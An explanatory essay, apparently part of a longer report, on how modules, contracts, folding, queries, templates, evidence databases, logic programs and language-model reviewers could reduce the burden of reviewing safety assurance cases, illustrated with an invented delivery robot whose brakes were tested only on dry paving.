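Rearranging a case could save far more time than improving its notation, if it let each reviewer safely ignore most of the case. Engineers divide cases into modules, write contracts between them, fold sub-arguments into single boxes, filter the nodes with queries, and reuse templates. Each of these techniques hides part of the case from a reviewer, so it could also hide a connection like the one between the robot's brakes and wet paving.

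### Modules with stated interfaces

A module is a part of an assurance case that someone can review separately, given stated assumptions about the other parts. Its interface consists of the claims, context and evidence that other modules may rely on. In GSN, the author marks the nodes for these items as public. A module that relies on one of them contains an "away" node, which repeats the claim and names the module that supports it. The reader can then see what the module relies on without reading the supporting argument. A separate diagram shows only the modules and their dependencies.

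Denney and Pai (2018), in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, give an example from AdvoCATE, the toolset they developed at NASA's Ames Research Center. The example is an assurance case for a ground radar system that helps uncrewed aircraft avoid other traffic. One module argues that the system detects other aircraft, another argues that the uncrewed aircraft can avoid them, and others cover subjects such as the phases of flight. The avoidance module contains an away node that refers to the detection module. A specialist in avoidance procedures can therefore take detection as given and leave a radar engineer to check it.

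Modules also create work. Denney and Pai warn that dividing a large argument without adequate tools can increase the effort, and someone has to keep the overview diagram consistent with the modules. AdvoCATE can regenerate the overview after an edit or flag it as out of date.

### The saving from 22 modules

A 506-node case could be divided into 22 modules of 23 nodes. Each module would have 23 × 22 / 2 = 253 pairs of nodes, for a total of 5,566 across the 22 modules. There would also be 22 × 21 / 2 = 231 pairs of modules. A reviewer who compared every pair of nodes inside each module, and then every pair of modules once, would make 5,797 comparisons. The undivided case has 127,765 pairs of nodes, so the division would remove about 95% of the comparisons. At one minute per comparison, the review would take about 97 hours instead of about a working year.

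Nearly all of this saving comes from comparing each pair of modules once instead of comparing their nodes pair by pair. Any two modules have 23 × 23 = 529 pairs of nodes with one node in each module, so the 231 comparisons replace 122,199. This is safe only if the interfaces capture every interaction that matters. Longer interfaces can capture more, but they reduce the saving.

| Statements in each interface | Comparisons between modules | Total, with those inside modules |
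|---|---|---|
| 1 | 231 | 5,797 |
| 3 | 2,079 | 7,645 |
| 5 | 5,775 | 11,341 |
| 10 | 23,100 | 28,666 |
| 23 (every node) | 122,199 | 127,765 |

Even with ten statements in each interface, the reviewer avoids more than three-quarters of the comparisons, so interfaces can be fairly detailed. Omissions are a bigger problem. If each node affects five others, 1,265 pairs interact. A good division might keep 90% of these inside modules, leaving about 127 that cross a boundary. If the interfaces capture 95% of those, they miss about six, which reviewers who rely on the interfaces won't find. The percentages are invented, but a single missed interaction was enough to make the robot unsafe in the rain.

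Smaller modules can reduce the total further in this calculation, to 3,565 comparisons with 46 modules of 11 nodes. But they also separate more nodes that affect one another, so the interfaces have to capture more dependencies.

### Contracts between the parts

McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, propose a stricter way of writing interfaces, which they adapt from computer science. Both work for DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and offshore equipment. An assume-guarantee contract pairs a property that a component provides with the assumptions under which it provides it. For the delivery robot, the method would go roughly like this:

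1. The team writes a contract for the whole robot. The robot stops before it touches a pedestrian, assuming town-centre pavements, dry or wet, and nobody stepping out less than 2 metres ahead.
2. The team writes a contract for each component. The brakes stop the robot within 1 metre, assuming dry paving.
3. The team matches each component's assumptions with statements that should make them true, which may be another component's guarantees or the assumptions for the whole robot.
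4. Specialists write a module for each component, arguing that it provides its guarantee whenever its assumptions hold.
5. Someone writes a short module for each match, arguing that one statement really does imply the other.

The last step would expose the wet-pavement flaw, because "dry or wet" doesn't imply "dry". The two facts, once a hundred pages apart, are now side by side. But this works only if the brake engineer wrote "assuming dry paving" in the contract. An engineer who has always tested indoors may not realise that this is an assumption.

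McGeorge and Glomsrud's example has a system, three components and four matches, which makes eight modules. If the team replaces a component, reviewers can reuse every module whose assumptions and matches stay the same. This follows from the method's logic if the contracts are complete, which McGeorge and Glomsrud leave to specialists to verify. Specialists don't have to learn the theory of contracts, because they see only ordinary statements about their own component. McGeorge and Glomsrud expect the method to improve efficiency and quality, but they report no trial in which reviewers worked faster or found more flaws.

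### Hazards that cross modules

In autonomous systems, hazards often come from how the parts combine. De Niz and Moreno (2023), in *Large Scale Assurance*, a briefing to the US Army from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, point out that people are often unaware of how the assurance of one subsystem depends on another. They describe modules as only a "syntactic vehicle" for connecting parts of a case. Unlike proved theorems, which give a certain result when combined correctly, two sound modules can still add up to an unsafe system.

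Such a hazard can exist when nothing has failed. The slides *Automated Assurance Cases*, by Denney and Pai, describe uncrewed aircraft flights that measured Arctic ice off Alaska while a ground radar monitored other air traffic. The analysis covered five radar system states, eight phases of flight and three classes of environmental conditions, which give 120 combinations. About 26 cases could lead to a mid-air collision. In one of them, the radar system works exactly as required, but while the uncrewed aircraft is outbound, another aircraft approaches through airspace that the radar doesn't cover. A module that dealt only with radar failures would miss this hazard.

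A perception error can likewise be harmless with one planner and dangerous with another. Suppose the delivery robot's detector locates people to within 0.3 metres. The error makes no difference while the planner stops for anyone in the robot's path. The company then installs a new planner that keeps going when the person ahead is walking away, so that the robot can get along a busy street. It estimates people's speed from two positions half a second apart. If the first position is 0.3 metres too close and the second 0.3 metres too far, a person standing still appears to be walking away at 1.2 metres a second. If this mistake delays the stop by half a second, the robot travels another 0.8 metres, but it had only 0.3 metres to spare even on dry paving.

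Both modules could pass review, because the detector is as accurate as before and the planner may perform perfectly in a simulation that gives it exact positions. The detector's reviewer has no reason to think about walking speed, and the planner's reviewer may not know that the positions the planner receives in practice jump around.

Contracts can help here if the people writing them look for the interaction. Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues (2024), in *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification*, tried this on a passenger ferry that avoids collisions by adjusting its speed along a fixed route. They began with the ways the planner's commands could be unsafe, such as ordering too high a speed, and then looked for causes, including wrong information from the perception system. Each such perception error leads to an assumption in the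 planner's contract and a matching guarantee in the perception system's contract.

The ferry's planner needs the position, speed, heading and course of every obstacle "within a minimum (agreed) accuracy", and the perception system has to guarantee this. Under a similar contract, the delivery robot's team would have to agree on an accuracy for walking speed as well as position. A reviewer who compared that contract with what the detector guarantees would find no guarantee about speed.

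Glomsrud and colleagues don't yet give a figure for the agreed accuracy. They are still researching how to use a contract to decide which situations to simulate, how to score the results, and how closely the simulation must resemble the real surroundings. They also describe safety as emergent, meaning it arises from interactions among the ferry's components and between the ferry and its environment. Contracts give reviewers a good place to record these interactions, but someone has to identify each one first.

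Software can check some of the assumptions. In an example from de Niz and Moreno, a timing analysis is valid only if the longer of two tasks' repeat intervals is a multiple of the shorter. If the intervals are 10 and 15, the software reports that the assumption is false. The engineer can change 15 to 20 or choose an analysis that doesn't need the assumption. This check is useful because people easily overlook such conditions. Other assumptions are much harder to express as a formula, such as the assumption that 3,000 filmed pedestrians are typical of the people a robot will meet.

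### Folding a sub-argument into one box

Folding lets a reader close parts of a case without splitting it into separate pieces. *Hierarchical Safety Cases* (Denney and Whiteside, 2012) describes three kinds of foldable box, all now in AdvoCATE. A hierarchical goal contains a claim and some or all of the argument beneath it. A hierarchical strategy combines several argument steps into one. Hierarchical evidence replaces a finished sub-argument with what looks like a single item of evidence. Boxes can be nested but can't partly overlap. AdvoCATE treats a box as unfinished if anything inside it is unfinished, so closing a box doesn't hide that something is missing.

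However, closing a box can hide an assumption. To avoid clutter, Denney and Whiteside put context, assumptions and justifications inside the box along with the steps they belong to. Folding the robot's argument from its strategy downwards reduces its ten nodes to three: the top claim, its context and a box with a label such as "Stopping argument". The 2-metre assumption, which reviewers are most likely to disagree about, is then hidden inside the box with the brake test report.

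The person who folds parts of an assurance case out of view also decides which claims are unimportant. In the case for NASA's Swift uncrewed aircraft, the developer treated two claims about the autopilot as trivial and folded them away: that part of the software had started up properly, and that the previous, current and next waypoints were properly defined. Both may well have been routine, but an autopilot that otherwise works correctly can fly to the wrong place if a waypoint is badly defined, so a reviewer might want to decide for themselves whether to skip that claim.

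Folding is probably most useful at the start of a review, when the reader is trying to identify the main claims and the overall plan. For a thorough review, someone still has to open and read every folded part.

### Showing only the relevant nodes

A query selects the nodes that match a condition. The author tags nodes with details such as the severity of a risk or the number of a regulation, and the reviewer asks for a particular tag. Denney and Pai demonstrated this on a part of the Swift case about the aircraft's nose unexpectedly pitching down during landing. They asked for every claim tagged with a regulation and everything beneath those claims. The query reduced 123 nodes to ten, in two separate fragments.

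The result made it easy to see that neither fragment led to any evidence. A regulator interested only in how the case dealt with the regulations could have learned this without reading the other 113 nodes. A narrower query about the rule on landing approach speeds returned only one of the fragments.

A query can find only what the author has tagged. A reviewer who asked for everything about braking in the robot's case would get the braking claim and the test report, but probably not the context node that mentions wet pavements, because few authors would think to tag that node "braking". AdvoCATE can show placeholders with the number of nodes it has hidden, but a reviewer can't judge from that number whether the hidden nodes matter.

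In the version Denney and Pai describe, each query covers only one diagram, and users can't combine folding with modules. Reviewers therefore can't use a query to trace a problem from the detector's module into the planner's, which is probably where they would most want help.

Software can also select nodes by their influence instead of their subject. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) discusses giving each node and link a level of confidence and using these levels to estimate confidence in the top claim. The analysis then highlights nodes where more confidence would significantly improve that estimate. This might help a reviewer with only a week decide what to read, but it can't highlight a consideration that is missing from the case.

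### Filling in a template

An argument template is an argument with blanks to fill in. One of Denney and Pai's templates starts with the claim that a hazard is mitigated. It divides the hazard into smaller hazards or into causes and modes of failure, then links each of those to a mitigation and each mitigation to a safety requirement. The AdvoCATE tool fills in the blanks from a table and repeats branches as needed. For the Swift aircraft, one cause in the table is mechanical decoupling. The mitigations are better fasteners and a pre-flight check, which lead to requirements for locking mechanisms and a checklist entry.

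Denney and Pai expect a template to take less effort to understand than the argument it generates, because it is smaller, and it can be much smaller. Colleagues at NASA Ames used this approach to turn more than 500 requirements for a model of a twin-engine transport aircraft into an argument with well over 2,000 nodes. In principle, a reviewer could check the template once and then check the table, which is much less repetitive than reading every node.

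The table still needs careful checking. In Denney and Pai's published example, the requirement for locking mechanisms is numbered RF.166 in the hazard table but RG.166 in the generated argument, which also labels mechanical decoupling a "hazard mode" although it is numbered as a cause. These are probably just slips in preparing the example. But the generated diagram looks as orderly with them as without them, so a reviewer who trusted the template could easily miss a more serious mistake.

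### What the AdvoCATE examples demonstrate

These examples show that the software can rearrange arguments about real aircraft and greatly reduce what is on the screen. Besides the query, another example is a fragment about avoiding other aircraft. Partly folding it reduces it from 45 nodes to 26 boxes, some of which are only frames around others.

These examples don't show that reviewers understand the arguments better. Denney and Pai hypothesize that automation will reduce the time and effort people spend understanding and evaluating arguments, but they report no trial with readers. The 2,000-node argument demonstrates templates, so it is not evidence that folding or queries make a case of that size manageable. The worked examples of folding and queries are small enough that a patient reviewer could probably manage with the original diagrams.

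The Federal Aviation Administration accepted the safety case for the Arctic flights, but that doesn't show whether these views lower the load on reviewers. The agency received mainly a report and didn't require an explicit argument, so its decision shows that a regulator could review an uncrewed aircraft operation without any of them.

### When a template looks familiar

Templates for autonomous systems are more ambitious because they outline the whole case. One example is the BIG argument. Another is the template from Edge Case Research, a US company that advises developers of driverless vehicles. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) contains the first nine levels of this template. The top claim is that the automated driver is safe enough for the conditions in which it will operate. Three branches support this claim, covering the organisation's safety culture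 and management, the engineering of the system, and its operation on the road.

Wagner and Carlan compare their template with other companies' published outlines. They fit all five of Aurora's main claims under their three branches and find similar ideas in Waymo's framework. This overlap could plausibly help a regulator who has read one such case find information faster in the next, but the comparison covers the outlines' contents and doesn't measure review time.

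Reviewers may also need the most help outside the shared part. Wagner and Carlan acknowledge that it is hard to make a template useful without dictating too much, so theirs concentrates on processes and leaves the details to each developer. Those details would include how a particular detector interacts with a particular planner. Wagner and Carlan also call for interfaces between the automated driver's safety case and the case for the vehicle around it, with assumptions and guarantees much like DNV's.

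Familiarity reduces cognitive load because an experienced reviewer can take in a well-known argument as a single chunk, but it may also discourage them from examining its parts. Suppose the delivery company based its stopping argument on a template written for a warehouse robot. Warehouse floors are dry, so the template has only one blank for braking distance. The author enters 1 metre, and a reviewer who has approved the same argument twenty times sees that every blank is filled. Nothing in the template prompts either of them to ask about rain, though a reviewer new to it might have asked.

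None of the work on templates described here measures how often this happens. The worry is reasonable given what is known about confirmation bias and the box-ticking in the Nimrod case, but templates could also reduce the problem. If someone added a blank for each type of surface, every later author would have to think about wet paving. Wagner and Carlan invite readers to send them defeaters for their template, and one good objection could improve many cases.

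As a simple precaution, McGeorge and Glomsrud recommend stating why each argument step is valid in the particular setting. Whoever writes the robot's assurance case would have to explain why one braking distance is enough for town-centre pavements in all weathers, which would be hard without looking up how the brakes were tested.

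## Whether structured evidence and logical checks can replace part of the reading

Anyone who wants to know how the company tested the robot's brakes has to read the report. If the engineers had also entered the test surface in a database, a program could have compared it with the surfaces named in the case and found that nobody had tested the brakes on wet paving. Several research teams have tried to reduce how much reviewers have to read by storing evidence as data and translating arguments into logic that a computer can check.

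### Evidence that a program can search

A program can make little use of a test result until someone records what was tested and how. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) calls this work evidence assembly. The team combines the results of individual tests into one item and attaches their provenance, which includes how the testers chose the tests, how they decided what counted as a pass, what equipment they used, and which versions of the requirements and software they tested. A cryptographic checksum can then reveal any later change to the package.

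For the delivery robot's brakes, an invented record might look like this.

| Entry | Value | What a program can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 40 stops, the longest 0.94 metres | Compare it with the 1 metre in G4 |
| Surface | Dry paving | Compare it with the surfaces in C1 |
| Brake software | Version 2.1 | Compare it with the version now installed |
| Supports | G4 | Find claims without evidence, and evidence without a claim |

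Missing evidence is the easiest problem to find. *Assurance Cases as Knowledge Graphs* (Castillo-Effen, 2024), a set of slides from Lockheed Martin, gives a small example whose top claim is that a system is secure. Of the two lower claims, the claim that the system has passed all its security tests has a results file as evidence, but the claim that it uses strong encryption has none. A query that checks whether every lower claim has evidence returns "false", and another that lists undeveloped claims returns the encryption claim.

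Comparing the version in the record with the version in the robot reveals outdated evidence. *Assuring Transformative Technologies* (Bloomfield, 2024) also lists a check for evidence that no claim uses. Such evidence may be irrelevant, but it might be a failed test on wet paving that someone chose not to mention. A reviewer who read the case from the top down would never find it.

These checks establish only that an item exists and has the right labels. In Castillo-Effen's example, the claim about security tests would pass even if the results file recorded a failure, because the query checks only that evidence is present. The surface check depends on someone having recorded the surface, much as AdvoCATE's queries depend on the author's tags.

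### ARCOS, its evidence store and ArcCert

DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for much of this work through its Automated Rapid Certification of Software (ARCOS) programme. DARPA's *Automated Rapid Certification Of Software* attributes slow certification to the use of human evaluators and the lack of a principled way to divide up their work. It warns that the evidence "can be overwhelming to human subject matter experts", whose evaluations may then be superficial, incomplete or far too slow. This is close to the overload claim, but it concerns military software in general, and DARPA gives no figures to support it.

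The programme's evidence store is the Rapid Assurance Curation Kit (RACK), from GE Aerospace and the software company Galois. It combines data from requirements tools, code repositories and other sources into a single knowledge graph, as explained in Vanderbilt ISIS's *Now Available on the ARCOS Tool Portal*. A knowledge graph stores facts as labelled links, such as "test 14 verifies requirement 3". RACK can reject a link to a requirement that doesn't exist, and users can list every requirement that has no test or whose tests failed.

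RACK can load 2.5 million of these facts in under 15 minutes, whereas a person reading one a second would need about 700 hours. This comparison overstates the time saved a little, because much of the data is bookkeeping that no reviewer would read in full. RACK also creates some bookkeeping. If one tool writes "REQ-12" and another writes "REQ 12" for the same requirement, the graph treats them as two requirements, and one may seem to have no test. A matching tool suggests likely duplicates, but a person has to decide whether they are the same.

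Judson (2024) reports in *DARPA sees automated tools helping streamline software certification* that by June 2024 Benjamin Bishop of DARPA considered automated evaluation technically viable. Bishop was more concerned about whether the rest of the Department of Defense would adopt the tools and whether people without PhDs could use them.

Lockheed Martin has since begun using ArcCert, a tool suite that builds assurance cases continuously alongside the company's software development and shows how far certification has progressed. Traub's *Transitioning Assurance Case Technology to Production* describes pilot projects that used it for DO-178 and Mil-Hdbk-516, a US military airworthiness handbook. Users reported spending less time and effort, but Traub gives no figures. Traub has led about 100 software reviews and audits, so the account deserves some weight, although it comes from the company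 that makes the tools.

The saving Traub describes is in preparing for certification, much of which is gathering and organising documents. It doesn't show that anyone judged the resulting cases faster or found more flaws in them. But if certification authorities receive complete evidence throughout a project instead of a pile of documents at the end, they presumably have more time to judge it.

### Deductive steps and reusable theories

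Another ARCOS project, Clarissa, covers the argument as well as the evidence. Its tools support Assurance 2.0, which requires argument steps to be deductive wherever possible, so that the lower claims guarantee the higher one. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that every inductive step contains an unstated doubt, which whoever writes the case should either remove or write down.

Castillo-Effen disagrees, and would have digital assurance cases use inductive arguments and leave decision-makers to weigh the benefits against the risks. The difference may be smaller than it looks. An inductive argument might be that the robot's brakes passed on dry paving, which suggests that they will work in town. A deductive argument might add the premise that wet paving makes no difference, and conclude that the brakes will work in town. The deductive argument is valid, but the added premise is false, so the robot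 is no safer, although a reviewer can see immediately which premise to challenge.

Assurance 2.0 allows only five kinds of argument step, which are meant to spare authors a bewildering choice. The robot's case could use all of them:

- **Concretion** replaces a vague claim with a precise one. "The robot is safe around people" becomes "the robot stops before it touches a pedestrian".
- **Decomposition** divides a claim, for example by hazard or by component.
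- **Calculation** works out one value from others, such as the stopping distance from the speed, the delays and the braking distance.
- **Substitution** moves from one object or property to a similar one, such as from the robot in the test to the robots on the street.
- **Evidence incorporation** connects a claim to its evidence.

Authors usually introduce evidence with two claims, one about "something measured" and one about "something useful". In the robot's case, the first claim is that it made forty stops within 1 metre on dry paving, and the second is that it will stop within 1 metre wherever the company uses it. The wet-pavement flaw is in the inference from the first claim to the second.

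Authors can justify such a move with a theory, which in Assurance 2.0 is a reusable piece of argument that experts justify separately. A theory of brake testing might set out which surfaces, loads and tyre conditions a test must cover before its results apply to a street. Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues give a real example in *CLARISSA*, from a case for ArduCopter, an open-source drone autopilot. The theory covers static analysis, in which a tool examines code without running it. It sets out in general terms what evidence would show that tool T guarantees property P of code C in environment E. The author fills in the actual tool, code and property, and must supply the evidence the theory requires.

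The ArduCopter case uses four theories, and Bloomfield needed only ten generic ones to explain the core of a case for a demonstration reactor protection system. Listing the theories gives a reviewer a short summary of the reasoning, and Bloomfield wants summaries to produce "understanding not wallpaper".

Bloomfield and Rushby compare ordinary templates to macros, which copy text into each place that uses it, and theories to subroutines, which programmers write once and then call. Reviewers have to check every copy of a template, but if experts have already certified a theory, reviewers needn't re-examine the nodes it generates. They still have to check where the theory came from, whether it suits the setting, and whether the evidence supplied to it is relevant and strong enough.

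Reviewing a theory once, instead of each time it is applied, could save substantial time. Suppose a theory has 15 nodes and a case applies it 20 times. At ten minutes a node, reading all 300 nodes would take 50 hours. A reviewer who read the theory once and then checked three conditions for each application would have 75 items to check, which would take 12.5 hours at the same rate. Faults would also be easier to report. In the vertical separation case, one reviewer flagged the same bad inference 15 times; with a theory, one objection would have been enough. However, a mistake in a theory would affect every case that uses it.

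Bloomfield says that review effort shifts towards understanding the theories, assessing their relevance and validity, and trusting the tools. This may well be worthwhile, but reviewers have to learn the theories before they benefit.

Varadarajan and colleagues state that "Theories reduce cognitive load" but report no measurement, and nobody else seems to have published one. The claim is plausible for a reviewer who knows a theory well enough to treat it as a single chunk. It could be wrong at first for a newcomer, who has to understand an abstract statement about T, P, C and E as well as the case itself. Bloomfield's slides raise the possibility of generating many versions of a case and choosing one by "some psychological complexity metric", without naming a metric.

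### A logical check, worked through

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) explains how Clarissa can also translate an assurance case into s(CASP), a logic programming system. For each node, the author records an object, a property and an environment. For the claim that ArduCopter's software is fit for purpose in its intended environment, these are the software, "fit for purpose" and the intended environment. The tool then turns evidence into facts, argument steps into rules and the top claim into a query. s(CASP) works backwards from the query, looking for rules and facts that would prove it. If it finds no proof, the user can run the opposite query and get an explanation of what is missing.

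One of the rules for ArduCopter finds any assessment that nobody has recorded as complete. In Murugesan and colleagues' illustration, it finds the security assessment. A rule of the same form could catch the robot's braking flaw. A simplified program would have five lines:

```
surface(dry).
surface(wet).
brake_tested(dry).
untested(S) :- surface(S), not brake_tested(S).
?- untested(S).
```

The first two lines are facts from the context node, and the third comes from the record of the brake test. The fourth is a rule: S is untested if S is one of the surfaces and the program can't prove that anyone tested the brakes on it. The last line is the query for an untested surface.

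The system first tries "dry", which fails because the third line proves that someone tested the brakes on dry paving. It then tries "wet" and finds no fact or rule to prove that anyone tested them on wet paving, so it returns S = wet, along with its reasons.

In this logic, "not" counts a test as missing whenever its record is missing. If the report on wet paving exists but nobody has entered it, the program raises a false alarm, which does little harm. Other errors are more dangerous because they hide a missing test. If someone entered "brake_tested(wet)" after trying the robot on a slightly damp workshop floor, the query would find nothing wrong. It would also miss ice, because nobody has listed ice as a surface.

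Other rules check for contradictions. Murugesan and colleagues give the example of a component that has "no vulnerabilities" in one place and "residual security risks" in another. The computer can't detect this conflict until someone who knows the subject writes a rule for it. The rule can then run on every later version of the case, which is probably where these checks save the most work.

Someone also has to confirm that the logical version of each claim means the same as the English. Bloomfield reports that language models convert claims into logical form with about 96% accuracy. At that rate, about six of the 146 claims in the CERN case would be converted incorrectly, and the logical checks would then test claims the author didn't make.

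Murugesan and colleagues expect this kind of automation to "significantly alleviate the cognitive load on evaluators". They mention trials on avionics and nuclear cases and positive feedback from authors and evaluators, but they don't report any measurement of load or how many flaws the tools found or missed.

### Reviewing only what has changed

The savings could be larger when a reviewer sees a case for the second time. When it announced its part in ARCOS, GE Research (2022) said that recertifying modest code changes can require up to $5 million and a year of work. The company was promoting a remedy, and its figure covers the whole process rather than review alone.

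Change analysis follows the links between evidence and claims. If the robot's company installs the slower detector, with its 0.35-second delay, the software marks the evidence for the old detector as outdated, then marks everything that depends on it. In the ten-node case, it would mark the detection results, G2, S1 and G1. In a 506-node case where most nodes have three others beneath them, the path from an item of evidence to the top claim contains about seven nodes. At ten minutes each, the reviewer would need a little over an hour, compared with 84 hours for the whole case.

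However, the marked nodes don't include A1, the assumption that nobody steps out less than 2 metres ahead. The slower detector is dangerous because it increases the stopping distance beyond those 2 metres. An Assurance 2.0 case would handle the update better if its author had written the stopping distance as a calculation step. Software could then recalculate it as nearly 2.1 metres and report that it exceeds 2. Change analysis can safely limit a second review only if the author has recorded the dependencies, and the interfaces between modules had the same problem.

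Some researchers also want cases to update automatically from operating data. Castillo-Effen calls the way cases go out of date "assurance rot", and wrote in 2024 that people want continuous evaluation but can't do it with current assurance cases. Some of the necessary tools exist. *OntoGSN* (2025) provides free software for storing, querying and editing cases as linked data. *Continuous safety & security evidence generation, curation and assurance case construction* demonstrates a system that continuously produces evidence with several analysis tools and passes it to RACK, but this evidence comes from development rather than daily use.

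For the delivery robot, A1 is an obvious candidate for automatic updating. The robots could log each time somebody steps out less than 2 metres ahead, and the software could attach a defeater to A1 after the first such event. A person would still have to repair the argument by deciding whether to slow the robots down, avoid that street or accept the risk.

Operating data can also be misleading. A robot can't log a pedestrian it failed to detect, so a month without recorded misses could mean that the detector works well or that it is missing people. To tell which, the company would need an independent source, such as complaints from the public or a sample of video that staff review.

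### What logic cannot check

Bloomfield and Rushby call an argument valid if its steps fit together, and sound if people also have good enough reasons to accept every step. Their tools can largely guarantee that the steps fit together, but soundness depends on human judgement, especially at the bottom of the case, where an observation has to support a claim about the world. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that these bottom steps need the methods of epistemology, the study of justified belief, rather than logic.

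One method they recommend measures how much an item of evidence adds to a reviewer's confidence in a claim. It comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes:

Keynes(C, E) = log [P(C | E) / P(C)]

P(C) is the reviewer's confidence in the claim without the evidence, and P(C | E) is their confidence with it. Suppose a reviewer starts out 60% confident that the robot stops within 1 metre on wet paving. Forty good stops on dry paving might raise this to 62%, which gives a score of about 0.01 using logarithms to base 10. Forty good stops on wet paving might raise it to 95%, for a score of 0.20. The formula shows how little the dry tests contribute, but the numbers are one reviewer's opinion, and another's might differ.

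Combining such numbers is hard in a large case. Varadarajan and colleagues prefer a deliberately cautious method, which is to add up the doubts, so that if four lower claims are each 2% doubtful, the claim above them is 8% doubtful. But under this rule, a case with 100 items of evidence, each 99% certain, could have a top claim that is 100% doubtful, a result useless to the reviewer. Bloomfield and Rushby use the numbers mainly to decide where to put more effort, and don't let them replace the judgement of soundness.

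Machine learning makes the evidence easier to dispute. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that testing alone can't justify very high confidence in a critical system. That confidence also requires a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which they consider infeasible for learned components. They would prefer to surround these components with simpler guards, but a guard for a self-driving car often needs machine learning too, to perceive other vehicles. The case may then depend on a claim such as "the guard detects pedestrians", which reviewers can reasonably dispute even if the reasoning that relies on it is good.

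Mathematics does not have this difficulty, so a computer can replace much of the reading, as a recent proof shows. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof, found with the company's AI, Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed the result with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

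Reading the proof at one line a second would take more than two years of 40-hour weeks, but nobody has to read it. Mathematicians need to judge whether the statement in Lean correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis, and to trust the checking program. The length of the proof makes almost no difference to either task.

A Lean proof rests on a few standard axioms, however long it gets, but each new item of evidence in an assurance case adds a premise that somebody has to judge. A reviewer therefore can't accept an assurance case after studying only its top claim, as they could with a Lean proof. If they could, the overload claim would be wrong. People also disagree more about what the top claim of an assurance case should be. G1, for example, ignores the blocked wheelchair user. A computer could verify the robot's stopping calculation in a fraction of a second, but it would get the same answer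 whether the braking distance of 1 metre came from a wet street or a dry corridor.

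## Whether language models help reviewers or weaken their understanding

A logic program can detect that the brakes were never tested on wet surfaces, but only if someone has entered the test surfaces as data. A language model can take the brake test report as written, identify that it covers only dry paving, and flag the lack of wet tests. If models did this dependably, reviewers could hand over much of the search for defeaters, but they might then approve arguments they had never thought through.

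### How a model reviews a case

Yu and colleagues ran what seems to be the main published test, using five GSN cases of 24 to 76 elements. Four were for review, including one for a pain-relief pump and one for the part of a driverless car's software that predicts how other road users will move. The fifth served as a worked example. A review went roughly like this:

1. The researchers rewrote the diagram as structured text.
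2. They gave the model an explanation of GSN and one of Kelly's four stages to use as its criterion.
3. In two of the three versions of the prompt, they added step-by-step instructions and a fixed notation for the answer. "Issue" names an element and repeats its text, "Description" explains the problem, and "Suggest" proposes a repair.
4. In one of those two versions, they also included the example case and a person's review of it.
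5. The model listed the problems it found and gave the case a mark from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed).

For the delivery robot, a good answer would name G2, explain that it puts no time limit on detection, and suggest adding one.

The researchers ran four models five times on every combination of case, stage and prompt, which produced 960 reviews. One researcher rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for informativeness, usefulness and coherence. Coherence here mostly means freedom from invented content. The table shows the average of the three ratings.

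| Model | Plain prompt | With steps | With steps and an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 |

The step-by-step instructions helped every model, but detailed reviews weren't necessarily useful. With the longest prompt, the best-rated model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 1.1 for informativeness but 3.0 for usefulness when it tried to defeat the arguments (lower scores are better). It was most useful when checking the arguments' form, where it averaged 1.9 for usefulness, but ordinary software can already do some of that checking.

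Some mistakes were basic. The pump's case has two claims labelled G3. The claim about giving too little of the drug has support, but the claim about giving too much does not. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported the unsupported claim, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reported both as unsupported. All four models sometimes failed to list every duplicated label, a task that a few lines of code could do perfectly.

The models also raised false alarms about documents that the cases cite, because the researchers had no copies to provide. Without the test report, for example, a model could produce a question about whether the robot's brakes work in the rain, but it couldn't detect that the report covers only dry paving.

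Nobody had a list of the real flaws in the four cases, so the study can't show how many the models missed. The four models came out in 2024 or the first half of 2025, so their scores probably understate what a current model can do. No comparable test of 2026 models seems to have appeared.

### When several models agree

In Yu and colleagues' test, the models showed little agreement in the marks they gave the cases, so a reviewer who consulted several of them would have had little consensus to rely on. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 and was negative in nine of twelve comparisons.

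Newer models agree much better, at least on another task. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026), a study of safety in models that handle images as well as text, used GPT-5 as a judge. GPT-5's kappa was 0.68 with human annotators, and 0.82 and 0.83 with two other recent models. The study treats both results as evidence that GPT-5 judges reliably. But models that agree with one another more than with people may share some mistakes.

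*Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for software defects in which model reviewers tried to refute one another's findings. In three documented cases, they agreed unanimously on a finding that was wrong. Adversarial review caught errors of reasoning but not errors of fact. Review of the robot's case could fail in the same way, since a dozen models could agree that the robot stops within 1 metre even if none of them had data on how it brakes on a wet street.

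One remedy is to combine the models with a different sort of check. *Beyond QASecClaw* (2026) sets out a design for reviewing software in which separate model assessors take roles such as identifying assumptions, then vote. Their decision to clear a program stands only if a conventional program checker confirms it for the same code and the same property. This is a sensible safeguard for a small program whose inputs run from 0 to 15, but no such checker exists for the claim that 3,000 filmed pedestrians are typical.

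### Models that propose defeaters

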